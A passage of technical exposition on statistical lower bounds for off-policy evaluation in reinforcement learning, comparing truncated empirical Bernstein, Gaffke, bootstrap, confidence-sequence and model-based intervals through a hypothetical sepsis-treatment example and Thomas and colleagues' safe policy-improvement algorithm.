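Next, divide by the cut-off. The rescaled values Zᵢ = Yᵢ/c lie between 0 and 1, which is the range that Maurer and Pontil's theorem requires. Their theorem gives an upper bound on an average, so Thomas and colleagues apply it to 1 − Zᵢ, which has the same variance as Zᵢ. Turning the result around gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

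E[Z̄] ≥ Z̄ − √[2s_Z² ln(2/δ) / n] − 7 ln(2/δ) / [3(n − 1)]

where s_Z² is the sample variance of the rescaled values. Multiplying by c undoes the rescaling. Since V(π) is at least E[Ȳ],

V(π) ≥ Ȳ − √[2s_Y² ln(2/δ) / n] − 7c ln(2/δ) / [3(n − 1)]

This is the empirical Bernstein inequality with c in place of b and the truncated values in place of the originals. If c equals b, the two inequalities are identical.

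The full theorem also allows a different cut-off cᵢ for each patient, which is useful when the records come from several policies with very different maximum weights. The expected value of Z̄ is then at most V(π) × (1/n) × Σ 1/cᵢ, so dividing by (1/n) × Σ 1/cᵢ in the last step gives a lower bound on V(π).

A lower cut-off c shrinks the range term and usually the variance, but it also lowers the average. In the running example, the average always falls by more than the two subtracted terms do, so the best choice is c = 16, which truncates nothing. Lowering c from 16 to 15 reduces the average by 0.028, because 2.8% of patients have a weighted return of 16, but reduces the two subtracted terms by only 0.023. The bound is 0.29 at c = 8 and 0.24 at c = 1.

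Truncation helps when the largest possible values are very rare. Suppose each patient faces ten decisions, clinicians give the drug with probability 0.2, and the new policy would give it with probability 0.4. The maximum weight is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, but clinicians would give the drug all ten times to only one patient in ten million. Hoeffding's inequality and the ordinary empirical Bernstein inequality both give negative bounds. Truncating at about 7.6 lowers the average only from 0.70 to 0.62 and gives a bound of 0.44.

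| Bound at 95% for 1,000 patients, true value 0.70 | What it depends on | Two decisions, drug probability 0.8 instead of 0.2 | Ten decisions, drug probability 0.4 instead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Average, largest possible value | 0.08 | −39 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Average, variance, largest possible value | 0.34 | −8.3 |
| Anderson | Whole sample, largest observed value | 0.24 | 0.39 |
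| 2015 theorem, best cut-off, 950 patients | Truncated average and variance, cut-off | 0.32 | 0.44 |

### Choosing the cut-off

The last row of the table uses 950 patients because Thomas and colleagues spend one-twentieth of the data on choosing c. They compute the average and variance of the truncated values in this small part for each possible c. From these they predict the bound that the other patients would give:

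predicted bound = average of min(X, c) − √[2s_c² ln(2/δ) / m] − 7c ln(2/δ) / [3(m − 1)]

where s_c² is the variance of the truncated values in the small part and m is the number of patients in the large one. They take the c with the highest prediction, subject to a minimum of 1, and then calculate the actual bound from the large part alone.

The proof treats the cut-off c as a constant, so it would fail if c were chosen using the same patients as the evaluation. A cut-off that depends on those data varies from batch to batch along with the weighted returns, and the rescaled values are no longer independent of one another. Keeping the best of many cut-offs would also amount to running several tests. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) repeats the requirement that the cut-off be independent of the evaluation sample.

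A 2013 method by Bottou and colleagues did not meet this requirement. Thomas describes it as using the fifth-largest importance weight in the data as the cut-off and setting all larger weights to zero, so its guarantee is only approximate. It also discards the patients with the largest weights, whereas the 2015 theorem still counts them at the value c. In Thomas's tests on a small navigation puzzle, the exact bound was higher than Bottou's approximate one in every experiment.

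One-twentieth of a medical dataset may be too little to choose c. In the running example, that is 50 of 1,000 patients, and in about a quarter of random splits those 50 would include no survivor who received the drug twice. Their weighted returns would then all be 1 or less, the procedure would set c to 1, and the bound would drop to about 0.23. Thomas's dissertation uses one-fifth instead, on the grounds that this wastes at most 20% of the data. A split with no such survivor is very unlikely when 200 patients are set aside, but even with the best c, the remaining 800 give a bound of only 0.28. In an example this simple, an analyst who knows the maximum weight in advance would do better to set c = 16 and use all 1,000 patients.

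### The mountain-car and advertising tests

The toy problem in the 2015 paper was mountain car, in which a simulated car too weak to drive straight up a hill must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. Thomas and colleagues used 100,000 runs of a mediocre policy to evaluate a better one. The largest weighted return they observed was about 316, but the largest possible value was over a billion.

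Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 and the empirical Bernstein inequality gave −129,703. Both are so low because of that theoretical maximum. Anderson's inequality gave 0.055, compared with an average weighted return of 0.191. For 100,000 runs, it sets roughly the 430 largest weighted returns to zero, so those runs must have supplied about 70% of the total. The 2015 theorem, for which the best cut-off was around 100, gave 0.154, not far below the average.

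The advertising simulator was a harder test because each visitor could involve up to 20 choices of advertisement, and most visitors never clicked. Even with the 2015 theorem, data from 2 million visitors only just raised the lower bound above the existing policy's 0.0765 clicks per visitor. Thomas and colleagues thought such a small guaranteed gain might not be worth the cost of switching. Data from 3 million more visitors raised the bound to 0.0803, still below the new policy's true 0.086. The bound from Hoeffding's inequality never rose above −22, even with many more visitors.

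Thomas's dissertation reports a similar experiment on a simulator fitted to another company's data. The experiment had ten choices per visitor instead of 20, and Thomas used a lower-variance version of importance sampling. The current policy's click rate was 0.432%, and the new policy's true rate was 0.496%. It took only 100,000 visitors to get a lower bound of 0.447%. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which change mattered most, but shorter trajectories greatly reduce the maximum weight.

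Over 100 repetitions of each navigation experiment in the dissertation, the exact bounds had error rates near zero, although δ allowed 5%. They are this conservative because their guarantee covers every possible distribution. In the running example, the estimate would have to be more than four standard errors too high before the empirical Bernstein bound exceeded the true value. Bootstrap and t-test bounds are less conservative, but they only approximately limit the error rate to 5%.

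### Tighter bounds for a fixed number of patients

Later bounds avoid much of the looseness of the 2015 theorem. *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (Learned-Miller and Thomas, 2019) proves that a version of Anderson's bound is always at least as tight as Hoeffding's. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2021) introduces an exact bound that is never looser than Anderson's and is often much tighter. The paper suggests safe reinforcement learning as an application, because averages of weighted returns remain skewed even in samples well above 30. However, the improvement requires known limits at both ends. Without an upper limit on the weighted returns, its lower bound is the same as Anderson's, so it offers little for long hospital stays.

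A bound that Gaffke proposed in 2005 doesn't have this weakness. To compute it, the analyst divides the number 1 at random into n + 1 shares, with every possible division equally likely. Each patient gets one share, and the last goes to an imaginary patient whose weighted return is zero. The analyst multiplies each weighted return by its share and adds up the results, then repeats this many times on the same data with a new random division each time. The 5th percentile of the totals is the 95% lower bound. The calculation doesn't require a maximum weight or a cut-off, so the analyst doesn't have to set any patients aside.

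For years, nobody could prove that Gaffke's bound holds at least as often as its stated confidence level. Learned-Miller and Thomas derived the same bound another way, and in 2021 Phan and colleagues still described it as remarkably tight but unproven. *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables* (Vlassis and Thomas, July 2026) supplied the proof. The theorem covers independent, non-negative variables that need not have the same distribution, so it can be applied to records from hospitals with different known protocols.

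In the running example, with the same 1,000 patients, Gaffke's bound is about 0.57, much higher than the 0.34 from the empirical Bernstein inequality. In *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible*, Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026) proved that with enough data Gaffke's interval becomes as narrow as the usual one based on the normal distribution. In their simulations, it was the narrowest of five exact intervals on all five distributions they tried. It is still somewhat cautious. With samples of 30 from seven skewed distributions, a test allowed to be wrong 5% of the time was wrong 1.6% to 2.8% of the time.

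"Inadmissible" in that title means that another valid procedure is never worse and sometimes better. The improvements that Ming and colleagues found matter only in special cases and do not yet give a generally tighter interval. Bissias and Learned-Miller (2026), in *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound*, add that any valid lower bound higher than Gaffke's would have to rank some datasets in a different order.

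Zhu and Duchi offer two more exact tests for non-negative data and prove that an analyst may use whichever gives the stronger result, without correcting for having tried both. Their proofs allow certain kinds of dependence between observations, which Gaffke's does not. In their experiments, one of the tests and the combination of the two detected true differences substantially more often than Anderson's method or the empirical Bernstein method. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) provides Python and R packages for Gaffke's interval when the data take a limited set of known values, as they do in the running example.

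All of these bounds start from unbiased weighted returns, so the inequalities can't be applied directly to weighted importance sampling (WIS), which is biased. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020) derived a lower bound based on WIS by controlling its bias separately, in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*. The bound was tighter than its main competitors in their tests, but they derived it for problems with a single decision per person.

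### Bounds that allow repeated checks

The bounds so far assume that the analyst fixes the number of patients in advance. Suppose a hospital instead adds new patients every month, recalculates the bound and adopts the new policy as soon as the bound exceeds the baseline. Each recalculation is another chance of error, and the total probability of error can rise well above 5%. A *confidence sequence* avoids this problem because all its bounds are correct simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, 2021) develops such sequences for importance-weighted data.

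Their method works like a series of bets. To test whether V(π) could be as low as some value v, start with an imaginary capital of 1 and after each patient multiply it by

1 + λ × (X − v)

where λ is the size of the bet. The analyst may change λ between patients, but may base it only on earlier ones, and must keep it between 0 and 1/v so that the capital never becomes negative. If V(π) is v or less, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the probability that the capital *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If it does reach 20, the analyst can reject v. The lower bound is the smallest value not yet rejected.

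In the running example, a constant bet of 0.04 gives a bound of about 0.52 after 1,000 patients in the expected proportions. Gaffke's bound of 0.57 is higher, but it is valid for only one planned analysis. *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means* (2026) also notes that the proof of Gaffke's bound does not cover optional stopping.

In *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, Waudby-Smith and colleagues (2022) emphasise that the betting method does not require a maximum weight either. They and Karampatziakis and colleagues study problems with one decision per person, but the argument requires only that X is non-negative and has mean V(π), so X can also be the weighted return of a whole trajectory. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) uses bounds of this kind to find the best of several policies while data are still arriving.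 But *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) warns that direct importance weighting needs known action probabilities and performs worse when the data-collecting policy rarely takes an action that the new policy favours.

### How many patients would be enough?

Two million website visitors is far more than the 19,275 patients in Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis study or the 73,181 stays in the whole Boston database. The company in the 2015 paper had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so it could collect data on 2 million within weeks.

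The comparison somewhat overstates how many patients a medical evaluation would need, because the difference in clicks was so small. Dividing the returns by the maximum of 20 clicks per visitor puts them on a scale from 0 to 1, on which the new policy's advantage was about 0.0005. A rise in survival from 70% to 72% is 40 times as large. The running example is a better guide, and the table shows roughly how many patients it would take to bring the lower bound close to the true value of 0.70.

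| Gap between the 95% bound and the true value | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Gaffke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 153,000 | 26,000 | 7,000 |
| 0.02 | 959,000 | 141,000 | 46,000 |

By this measure, whether a sepsis cohort is large enough can depend on the choice of inequality. With 19,275 patients, Gaffke's bound would be within 0.05 of the true value, but the empirical Bernstein bound would not. These figures assume that the data match their expected values, so a policy that truly improved survival by exactly 0.05 would pass in only about half of all batches of the size shown.

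But the example has only two decisions. With 18 decisions and the same probabilities, the standard deviation of a weighted return rises from 2.6 to about 34,000, and a gap of 0.05 would require on the order of a trillion patients even with Gaffke's bound. No inequality can fix this, because almost nobody in the records received treatment resembling the new policy from start to finish.

A policy closer to current practice would take far fewer patients to test. If it gave the drug with probability 0.25 instead of 0.2 at each of the 18 decisions, Gaffke's bound would need about 500 patients for a gap of 0.05 and 3,000 for a gap of 0.02. But such a small change in treatment would probably change survival very little, so even a gap of 0.02 might be too wide to show the benefit.

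## Approximate bounds that need less data

An analyst who makes an assumption about the distribution of weighted returns can get a higher bound than the exact methods give for the same patients. The error rate is then only approximate. If the assumption is slightly wrong, a 95% bound might be too high in 3% or 7% of batches instead of the permitted 5%.

### Student's t bound

The most common assumption is that the average of the weighted returns follows a normal distribution. Individual weighted returns do not, but by the central limit theorem, an average of many independent values is approximately normal even when the values are skewed, if their variance is finite.

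To compute the bound, the analyst takes the average X̄ and the standard deviation s of the weighted returns, and divides s by √n to get the standard error. The analyst then multiplies the standard error by t, the 95th percentile of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, and subtracts the result from the average:

V(π) ≥ X̄ − t × s / √n

The value of t is almost 1.645 for large samples and is larger for small ones, to allow for error in s. In the running example with no drug effect, 1,000 patients give an average of 0.70, a standard deviation of 2.63 and a t of 1.646. The bound is 0.70 − 0.14 = 0.56, compared with 0.34 from the empirical Bernstein inequality and 0.08 from Hoeffding's. Bringing the bound within 0.05 of the true value would take about 7,500 patients, compared with 26,000 for the empirical Bernstein inequality and 153,000 for Hoeffding's.

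In this example the t bound is a little cautious, exceeding the true value in about 3% of batches of 1,000. A batch with too many survivors who received the drug twice has a high average, but it also has a high standard deviation, which lowers the bound. An upper bound calculated in the same way would fall below the true value in about 7% of batches.

This caution depends on the direction of the skew. Suppose the analyst uses the doubly robust estimate with the ideal prediction of 0.7 for every patient. A patient who received the drug twice contributes 5.5 if they survived and −10.5 if they died, so the long tail is on the low side. The t lower bound is too high in about 7% of batches. Thomas and colleagues warn that the error rate is not guaranteed to be below δ even with ordinary weighted returns, whose skew usually makes the t bound cautious.

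### The bias-corrected accelerated bootstrap

The *bootstrap* relies on the patients in the records being representative of the population, rather than on an assumption of normality. The analyst draws new batches from the records and measures how much the estimate varies among them. Thomas and colleagues use the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) version, which also adjusts for skew.

The analyst draws n patients at random, with replacement, from the n in the records, so some appear several times and others not at all. The average weighted return of this resample is one bootstrap average. The analyst repeats the draw 2,000 times, and the simplest bootstrap bound is the 5th percentile of the resulting averages.

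BCa chooses a slightly different percentile using two corrections. For the first, z₀, the analyst finds the proportion of bootstrap averages that fall below the original average and converts it to a position on the normal curve. A proportion of exactly one half gives z₀ = 0. For the second, the *acceleration* a, the analyst leaves out each patient in turn and recalculates the average. If dᵢ is the mean of these n recalculated averages minus the one without patient i, then

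a = Σ dᵢ³ / [6 × (Σ dᵢ²)^1.5]

which is positive when a few patients have unusually large weighted returns. The position of the bound on the normal curve is

z = z₀ − (1.645 − z₀) / [1 + a × (1.645 − z₀)]

In the running example, z₀ and a are both about 0.03, so z is about −1.51 instead of −1.645. That corresponds to the 6.5th percentile of the bootstrap averages instead of the 5th, and the bound is about 0.58.

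### "Safe" and "semi-safe" algorithms

Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm *safe* if, however the user tunes it, the probability that it proposes a policy that performs below a chosen minimum is at most δ. A safe algorithm may assume only that the environment matches its mathematical description. An algorithm is *semi-safe* if it would be safe except that it also makes a false but reasonable assumption, such as that the average is normally distributed. Their policy-improvement algorithm is therefore safe with the exact 2015 bound and semi-safe with the t bound or BCa.

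One defense of semi-safe algorithms is that real environments never match their descriptions exactly. If patients or treatments change over time, the resulting error may be much larger than any error from assuming normality. This is a fair point about hospitals, but the two errors can add up.

One simulation compared the three 95% bounds on samples from a skewed distribution with a known mean, a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 50. In 100,000 trials with samples of 20 to 2,000, the exact bound never exceeded the true mean. The t bound exceeded it less than 5% of the time in small samples, and this rate approached 5% as the samples grew. BCa's rate stayed at about 5% throughout, which makes it look like the best choice.

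But this test was fairly easy. The *skewness* (the average cubed deviation from the mean, measured in standard deviations) of that gamma distribution is 1.4, compared with 5.5 for the weighted returns in the running example and more than a million if that example had 18 decisions instead of two.

The case for semi-safe bounds has also weakened since 2015, when the exact alternatives were much looser. In the running example, Gaffke's exact bound gives 0.57, which is slightly above the t bound and almost equal to the BCa bound. For ordinary importance sampling with known action probabilities, an analyst now gains little by accepting an approximate error rate. Approximate methods are still useful for estimates that Gaffke's bound does not cover, such as weighted importance sampling (WIS), doubly robust estimates and fitted models.

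### Patients who are missing from the records

Every bootstrap resample is drawn from the patients in the records. If none of them has a huge weight, no patient in any resample does either, and the bootstrap averages vary far too little.

Suppose that patients face 18 decisions, that clinicians give the drug with probability 0.2, and that the new policy would give it with probability 0.8. In about 85% of batches of 1,000 patients, nobody receives the drug more than ten times. The estimate is then usually below 0.02, although the true value is 0.7. The bootstrap averages are all close to zero too, so a bootstrap interval would be narrow and miss the true value, no matter how many resamples were drawn.

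The lower end of that interval is still a valid lower bound when no return is below zero. If returns are negative, the error makes the bound too high instead of too low. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, used test problems with negative rewards and found in preliminary experiments that bootstrapped importance sampling gave overconfident bounds. They fixed this by rescaling returns to lie between 0 and 1. An analyst who scored survival as 0 and death as −1 would have the same problem, because without the rare patients who have large weights, the estimate would be close to zero, the best possible score.

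### Bootstrapping a biased estimate

To bootstrap WIS, the analyst recalculates the estimate on each resample, dividing by that resample's sum of weights. With 1,000 patients in the running example, the 95% bound is about 0.62, higher than any of the bounds based on ordinary importance sampling. Several sepsis studies have used bounds of this kind.

The bootstrap measures how much an estimate varies around its own average. If that average differs from the true value, the bound is shifted too. The "bias correction" in BCa does not fix this, because it compares the resampled estimates with the original estimate rather than with the true value.

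In the version of the example where patients who receive the drug twice survive only 40% of the time, the new policy's value is 0.508. A batch of 20 patients might include nobody who received the drug twice. If six of the seven who received it once survived, and nine of the 13 untreated patients did, WIS gives 0.84, and the 5th percentile of the bootstrap estimates is about 0.6. This bound is too high because the records contain no evidence of the harm from receiving the drug twice. With 1,000 patients, the problem largely disappears.

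Hanna and colleagues argue that this bias is harmless when the test is whether a new policy beats the one that produced the data. Because WIS is biased towards the value of current practice when there are few patients, a worse policy's bound may be too high but should still fall below that value. In the example, the bound of 0.6 is above the policy's true value of 0.508 but below the 0.688 for current practice, so the harmful policy correctly fails. If the hospital had set a fixed minimum of 0.55, the policy would have passed.

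### Avoiding the product of weights

The t bound and the bootstrap both still use importance weights that multiply 18 ratios together, one for each decision, and this product is the main difficulty. Methods based on a fitted model or on predicted returns don't need it. They estimate how patients in each state respond to each action, pooling patients who reached that state by different routes.

*Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* gives a formula that shows where the saving comes from. Let d_π(s,a) be the probability that a patient treated under the new policy is in state s and receives action a at step t, and let d_b(s,a) be the same probability under clinicians' policy. For fitted Q evaluation with a finite number of states, the variance of the estimate with many patients is 1/n times

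Σ over steps of the average under b of [(d_π(s,a) / d_b(s,a))² × Var(r + V(s′) | s,a)]

where V(s′) is the expected future return from the next state. Each step has a single ratio, and the ratios for different steps are never multiplied together.

In the 18-decision example, suppose the state does not include earlier doses. The ratio at the last step is then 4 or 0.25, and the standard deviation per patient is about 0.8, compared with 34,000 for ordinary importance sampling. A batch of 1,000 patients would give a lower bound of about 0.66.

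If the state includes the number of earlier doses, most of this gain disappears. Patients who have already had 14 doses are common under the new policy but extremely rare in the records, so d_π/d_b is again very large for them, and the standard deviation rises to about 18,000.

Leaving earlier doses out of the state is correct only if those doses don't affect the outcome. In the two-decision example with the harmful drug, fitted Q evaluation that ignored the first dose would give a bootstrap bound of about 0.61, although the true value is 0.508, and the bound would be wrong in almost every batch.

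### Bootstrapping a fitted model

Hanna and colleagues proposed bootstrapping a model of the environment. For each resample, the analyst fits a model, simulates patients under the new policy, and averages their returns. The lower bound is the 5th percentile of these averages over 2,000 resamples. The method needs no action probabilities and works even if the new policy always chooses the same action in a given state, which would make most importance weights zero.

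The method instead assumes that the model can represent how patients respond. Its guarantee is only asymptotic, meaning that the error rate approaches 5% as the number of patients grows, and it doesn't hold if the model has the wrong form. Hanna and colleagues also derived a limit on the model's bias, but it depends on the largest possible return and is too loose to subtract from the bound in practice.

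They tested the method on the mountain car problem and on a task in which a simulated agent moves between cliffs. It gave tighter bounds with less data than earlier bootstrap methods that used importance sampling alone. In mountain car, its error rate was well below 5% except in the smallest datasets, of only two trajectories. In the cliff task, they deliberately fitted a model of the wrong form, and the bound settled at too low a value, which was safe but looser than necessary. As they point out, a wrong model can just as easily make a bound too high.

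The mountain car results were safe partly because of a cautious rule for missing data. If the records had no example of an action in some state, the model kept the car where it was, which delays reaching the goal. A similar rule for sepsis would treat an untried dose as leaving the patient's condition unchanged, which could be dangerously optimistic.

Hanna and colleagues also bootstrapped the weighted doubly robust estimate, which they recommend when the quality of the model is unknown. But this estimate needs action probabilities and again uses the product of weights. When the model was wrong, the estimate also gave looser bounds than per-decision WIS until there was enough data.

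Hao, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference*, bootstrapped fitted Q evaluation in a similar way and proved that the resulting intervals approach the right error rate as the amount of data grows. Their proof covers predictions that are linear in a chosen set of features. It also requires *completeness*, which means that working back one step from any prediction the model can represent must give another prediction it can represent. *Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators* (2022) extends the bootstrap to a broader class of predictions.

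The bootstrap must resample whole patient trajectories, because the steps within each one depend on one another. In a small navigation task, Hao and colleagues found that resampling whole trajectories closely reproduced the true distribution of the estimate's errors, while resampling individual steps badly distorted it. The 90% intervals from whole trajectories were much narrower than those from the 2015 exact method, but they missed the true value too often with only ten trajectories. Hao and colleagues advise using more than 50 trajectories.

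They also tried the method with a neural network on a simulator of sepsis treatment with antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. They plotted joint confidence regions for two policies using data from 100, 300 and 500 simulated patients. The plots are encouraging, but they show only individual regions, so they do not measure how often such regions miss the true values.

### Bounds from the Bellman equation

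Correct predictions of future returns satisfy the *Bellman equation*: the prediction for a state and action equals the average of the immediate reward plus the prediction for the next state. Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*, use this equation to rule out wrong predictions. For a candidate prediction function Q, each recorded step i has an error

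eᵢ = rᵢ + γ × Σ over a′ of π(a′|s′ᵢ) × Q(s′ᵢ,a′) − Q(sᵢ,aᵢ)

where γ is a discount factor below 1. Even for the correct Q these errors are not zero, because patients respond unpredictably, but they average zero in every state. Simply squaring them would penalise this natural variation. The method instead multiplies the errors of pairs of steps, giving more weight to pairs with similar states and actions:

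loss(Q) = (1/n²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ eᵢ × K(i,j) × eⱼ

where K(i,j) measures the similarity. If Q is consistently wrong in some region, errors there have the same sign and the loss is large. The analyst calculates a threshold that the correct Q stays below with high probability, keeps every candidate below it, and reports the lowest policy value among those candidates.

This bound needs neither action probabilities nor importance weights, and its guarantee holds for any number of steps, not just in the limit. The main assumption is that the correct Q is among the candidates. On two simulated control tasks with 20 trajectories each, the intervals contained the true value and narrowed as data accumulated. Feng and colleagues also got narrower intervals by using fewer features to describe Q, but they caution that doing so is more likely to exclude the correct Q.

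The intervals narrow slowly. The threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the loss depends on the square of the errors, so the interval's width shrinks only in proportion to 1/n^(1/4). Halving the width takes 16 times as much data. Wang, Gao and Zha (2020) criticise the method for this slow rate in *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*.

*CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) also avoids the product of weights. It uses a single correction for each state and action, an estimate of how much more or less often the pair would occur under the new policy than in the records. To get a lower bound, it reweights the recorded steps to make the policy look as bad as possible, within a limit set by a statistical threshold. The method assumes that steps are independent, or nearly so over long trajectories, and that the chosen features can represent the correct Q.

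The basic guarantee is asymptotic. Dai and colleagues derived a correction that holds in finite samples, but they found it conservative and left it out of their experiments. Across 200 datasets for each setting, their intervals were narrower than t, bootstrap and empirical Bernstein intervals based on importance sampling, and their error rates were closer to the intended ones. The results were worse with 25 trajectories from a simulated robot arm. For that task they also measured errors against the median estimate of many neural networks trained on the same kind of data, not against the policy's actual value, so a bias shared by all the networks would not have shown up.

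Wang and colleagues drop the assumption that steps are independent. For each state, they consider every pattern of actions and next states within a set distance of the recorded pattern, and find the patterns that give the new policy its lowest value. A version of the guarantee holds in finite samples. However, the method requires a finite list of states, known or accurately estimated action probabilities, and records that cover every state. Its intervals are also wider when there are many states, by a factor of about ten for 100 equally common states.

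In one test, Wang and colleagues applied the asymptotic version of the interval to a toy healthcare problem with six conditions, the last of them death, and a choice of no drug, a low dose or a high dose. With up to about 220 trajectories, the 95% intervals missed the true value more than 5% of the time. Each trajectory had 300 steps, equivalent to 50 days of decisions made every four hours. They also could not use purely random treatment to produce the data, because patients would then hardly ever have been in two of the six conditions.

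If the analyst keeps the permitted distance fixed as data accumulate, the lowest value also covers future patients who respond somewhat differently from past ones. The analyst has to decide how much change to allow, because the old records cannot show how much will occur.

All these methods work better when the records cover the states and actions that the new policy would produce, but coverage is difficult to measure. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives an interval that is valid under completeness and has width proportional to √(C/n), where C measures how poorly the data cover the policy. The paper identifies this dependence on C as a problem for choosing policies by their lower bounds. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) proposes a coverage measure for cases where linear predictions can represent the correct Q but completeness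 does not hold. According to the paper, researchers had not settled on the right measure for these cases.

### Simulating new records

*Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, from September 2026, simulates new datasets instead of resampling the existing data. The analyst calculates how often each state and action led to each next state, and uses these proportions as a model. The model generates batches of patients treated not under the new policy but under the clinicians' policy, because the aim is to reproduce how datasets collected under that policy would vary. The analyst re-estimates the new policy's value from each batch. Unlike a bootstrap that resamples whole patients, this method can also use incomplete records, such as the first two days of a longer stay.

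The method assumes a finite set of states and requires that every state and action the new policy might produce has some chance of appearing in the records at the same step. The guarantee is asymptotic. In a simulated problem with two states and 100 trajectories, the method's 95% intervals averaged 1.36 in width, compared with 1.53 when resampling whole trajectories. Both kinds of interval contained the true value slightly less than 95% of the time. The results were less favourable in a harder navigation task with cliffs. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true value in that task, based on 100 datasets of each size.

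| Trajectories | Resampling whole trajectories | Simulating from a fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 93% | 72% |
| 100 | 99% | 86% |
| 200 | 94% | 88% |
| 500 | 93% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 94% |

Part of the reason may be a weakness shared with the ordinary bootstrap. If a state and action never led to some outcome in the records, the fitted model gives that outcome a probability of zero, so no simulated dataset contains it. Sepsis data would be vulnerable to this because 100 patient groups and 25 dose combinations make 2,500 state-action pairs at each step. Even the 19,275 patients in Gottesman and colleagues' study would average only about eight per pair, and many pairs would have none because clinicians concentrate on a few doses in each state.

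## Using the bound to change a policy

An analyst can use a lower bound to evaluate a policy that has already been chosen. To improve treatment, the analyst must also find a policy worth evaluating, without letting the search invalidate the test. In their 2015 policy-improvement algorithm, Thomas and colleagues used data from different patients for the search and the test.

### Search on one part, test on the other

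The analyst supplies the records, a minimum acceptable value and δ. The algorithm puts one-fifth of the trajectories in a search set and four-fifths in a test set. It uses the search set to choose one candidate policy, then uses the test set to calculate a lower bound on its value. If the bound reaches the minimum, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the old policy stays in use.

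For each policy it considers, the algorithm uses the search set to predict the lower bound that the test set would give. If the policy is predicted to pass the test, its score is its value estimated by weighted importance sampling (WIS); otherwise, its score is the predicted bound. The algorithm chooses the policy with the highest score as the candidate. This is the policy with the highest estimated value among those predicted to pass or, if there are none, the one predicted to come closest to passing.

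Suppose each dose of the drug in the running example adds ten percentage points to survival. Survival is then 70% with no dose, 80% with one and 90% with two, and current practice has a value of 0.74. Of 1,000 patients, 200 go to the search and 800 to the test. If the search data match their expected values, the t bound gives the following predictions.

| Probability of giving the drug at each decision | Estimated value | Predicted 95% bound from 800 patients |
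|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (current practice) | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.63 |

If the hospital sets a minimum of 0.70, the candidate is the policy that gives the drug with probability 0.74. Always giving the drug would save more patients, but the records contain too few people who received it twice to show this. If the minimum is instead 0.74, the algorithm predicts that every policy will fail, and it tests the one with the highest predicted bound, which gives the drug with probability of about 0.4. Although the drug works, that test will probably end in "no solution found".

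Any other learning method could choose the candidate, because the guarantee comes entirely from the final test. A bad search makes failure more likely but does not raise the error rate above δ, so the biased WIS estimate does no harm at the search stage.

### Why the algorithm tests only one candidate

The error rate can exceed δ if, instead of searching with only a fifth of the patients, we calculate a lower bound for every candidate from all the patients and return any policy that passes. Thomas and colleagues show this with two candidates. Each test can wrongly pass a bad policy with probability δ, and the procedure makes an error if either test does, so its error rate can be as high as 2δ.

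If 500 candidate policies are each tested with a 5% error rate, adding the error rates gives an upper bound of 25 on the chance of passing at least one bad policy. A probability cannot exceed 1, so this bound guarantees nothing. If all 500 policies were slightly worse than the minimum and each test had an error rate of exactly 5%, an average of 25 would pass. Because the tests share the same patients, the errors would tend to occur together, so many bad policies would pass on some batches of patients and none on others. The chance of at least one error could still be far above 5%. Testing 500 candidates is realistic, since Komorowski and colleagues chose their sepsis policy from 500 candidate models.

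A *Bonferroni correction* restores the guarantee by dividing δ among the candidates. For 500 candidates and a total of 5%, each test gets δ = 0.0001. In the running example with no drug effect, this lowers the t bound from 0.56 to 0.39 and the empirical Bernstein bound from 0.34 to −0.04. Splitting the data lowers the bounds much less. One test at δ = 0.05 on 800 patients gives a t bound of 0.55 and an empirical Bernstein bound of 0.28, regardless of how many policies the search covered.

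The test set keeps this advantage only if the analyst uses it once. An analyst who sees "no solution found", adjusts the search and tests a new candidate on the same 800 patients has run two tests, and the first result may have influenced the choice of the second candidate.

### Staying close to the old policy

A search on a small dataset tends to *overfit*, which means that it picks a policy suited to the accidents of those particular records. The algorithm expects such a policy to do very well, and then it fails the test. To prevent this, Thomas and colleagues limit how far the candidate can move from the initial policy by mixing the two:

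mixed probability of a = α × π(a|s) + (1 − α) × b(a|s)

where α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5 and the old policy chose an action 40% of the time, the mixed policy must choose it between 20% and 70% of the time.

Mixing also makes the importance weights much less extreme. Each ratio becomes α × π(a|s)/b(a|s) + (1 − α), so it can't fall below 1 − α, and a large ratio shrinks to about α times its size. In the running example, mixing with α = 0.25 lowers the policy's probability of using the drug from 0.8 to 0.35. If the drug has no effect, this reduces the standard deviation of a weighted return over 18 decisions from about 34,000 to 2.6, which is roughly the unmixed policy's standard deviation over two decisions.

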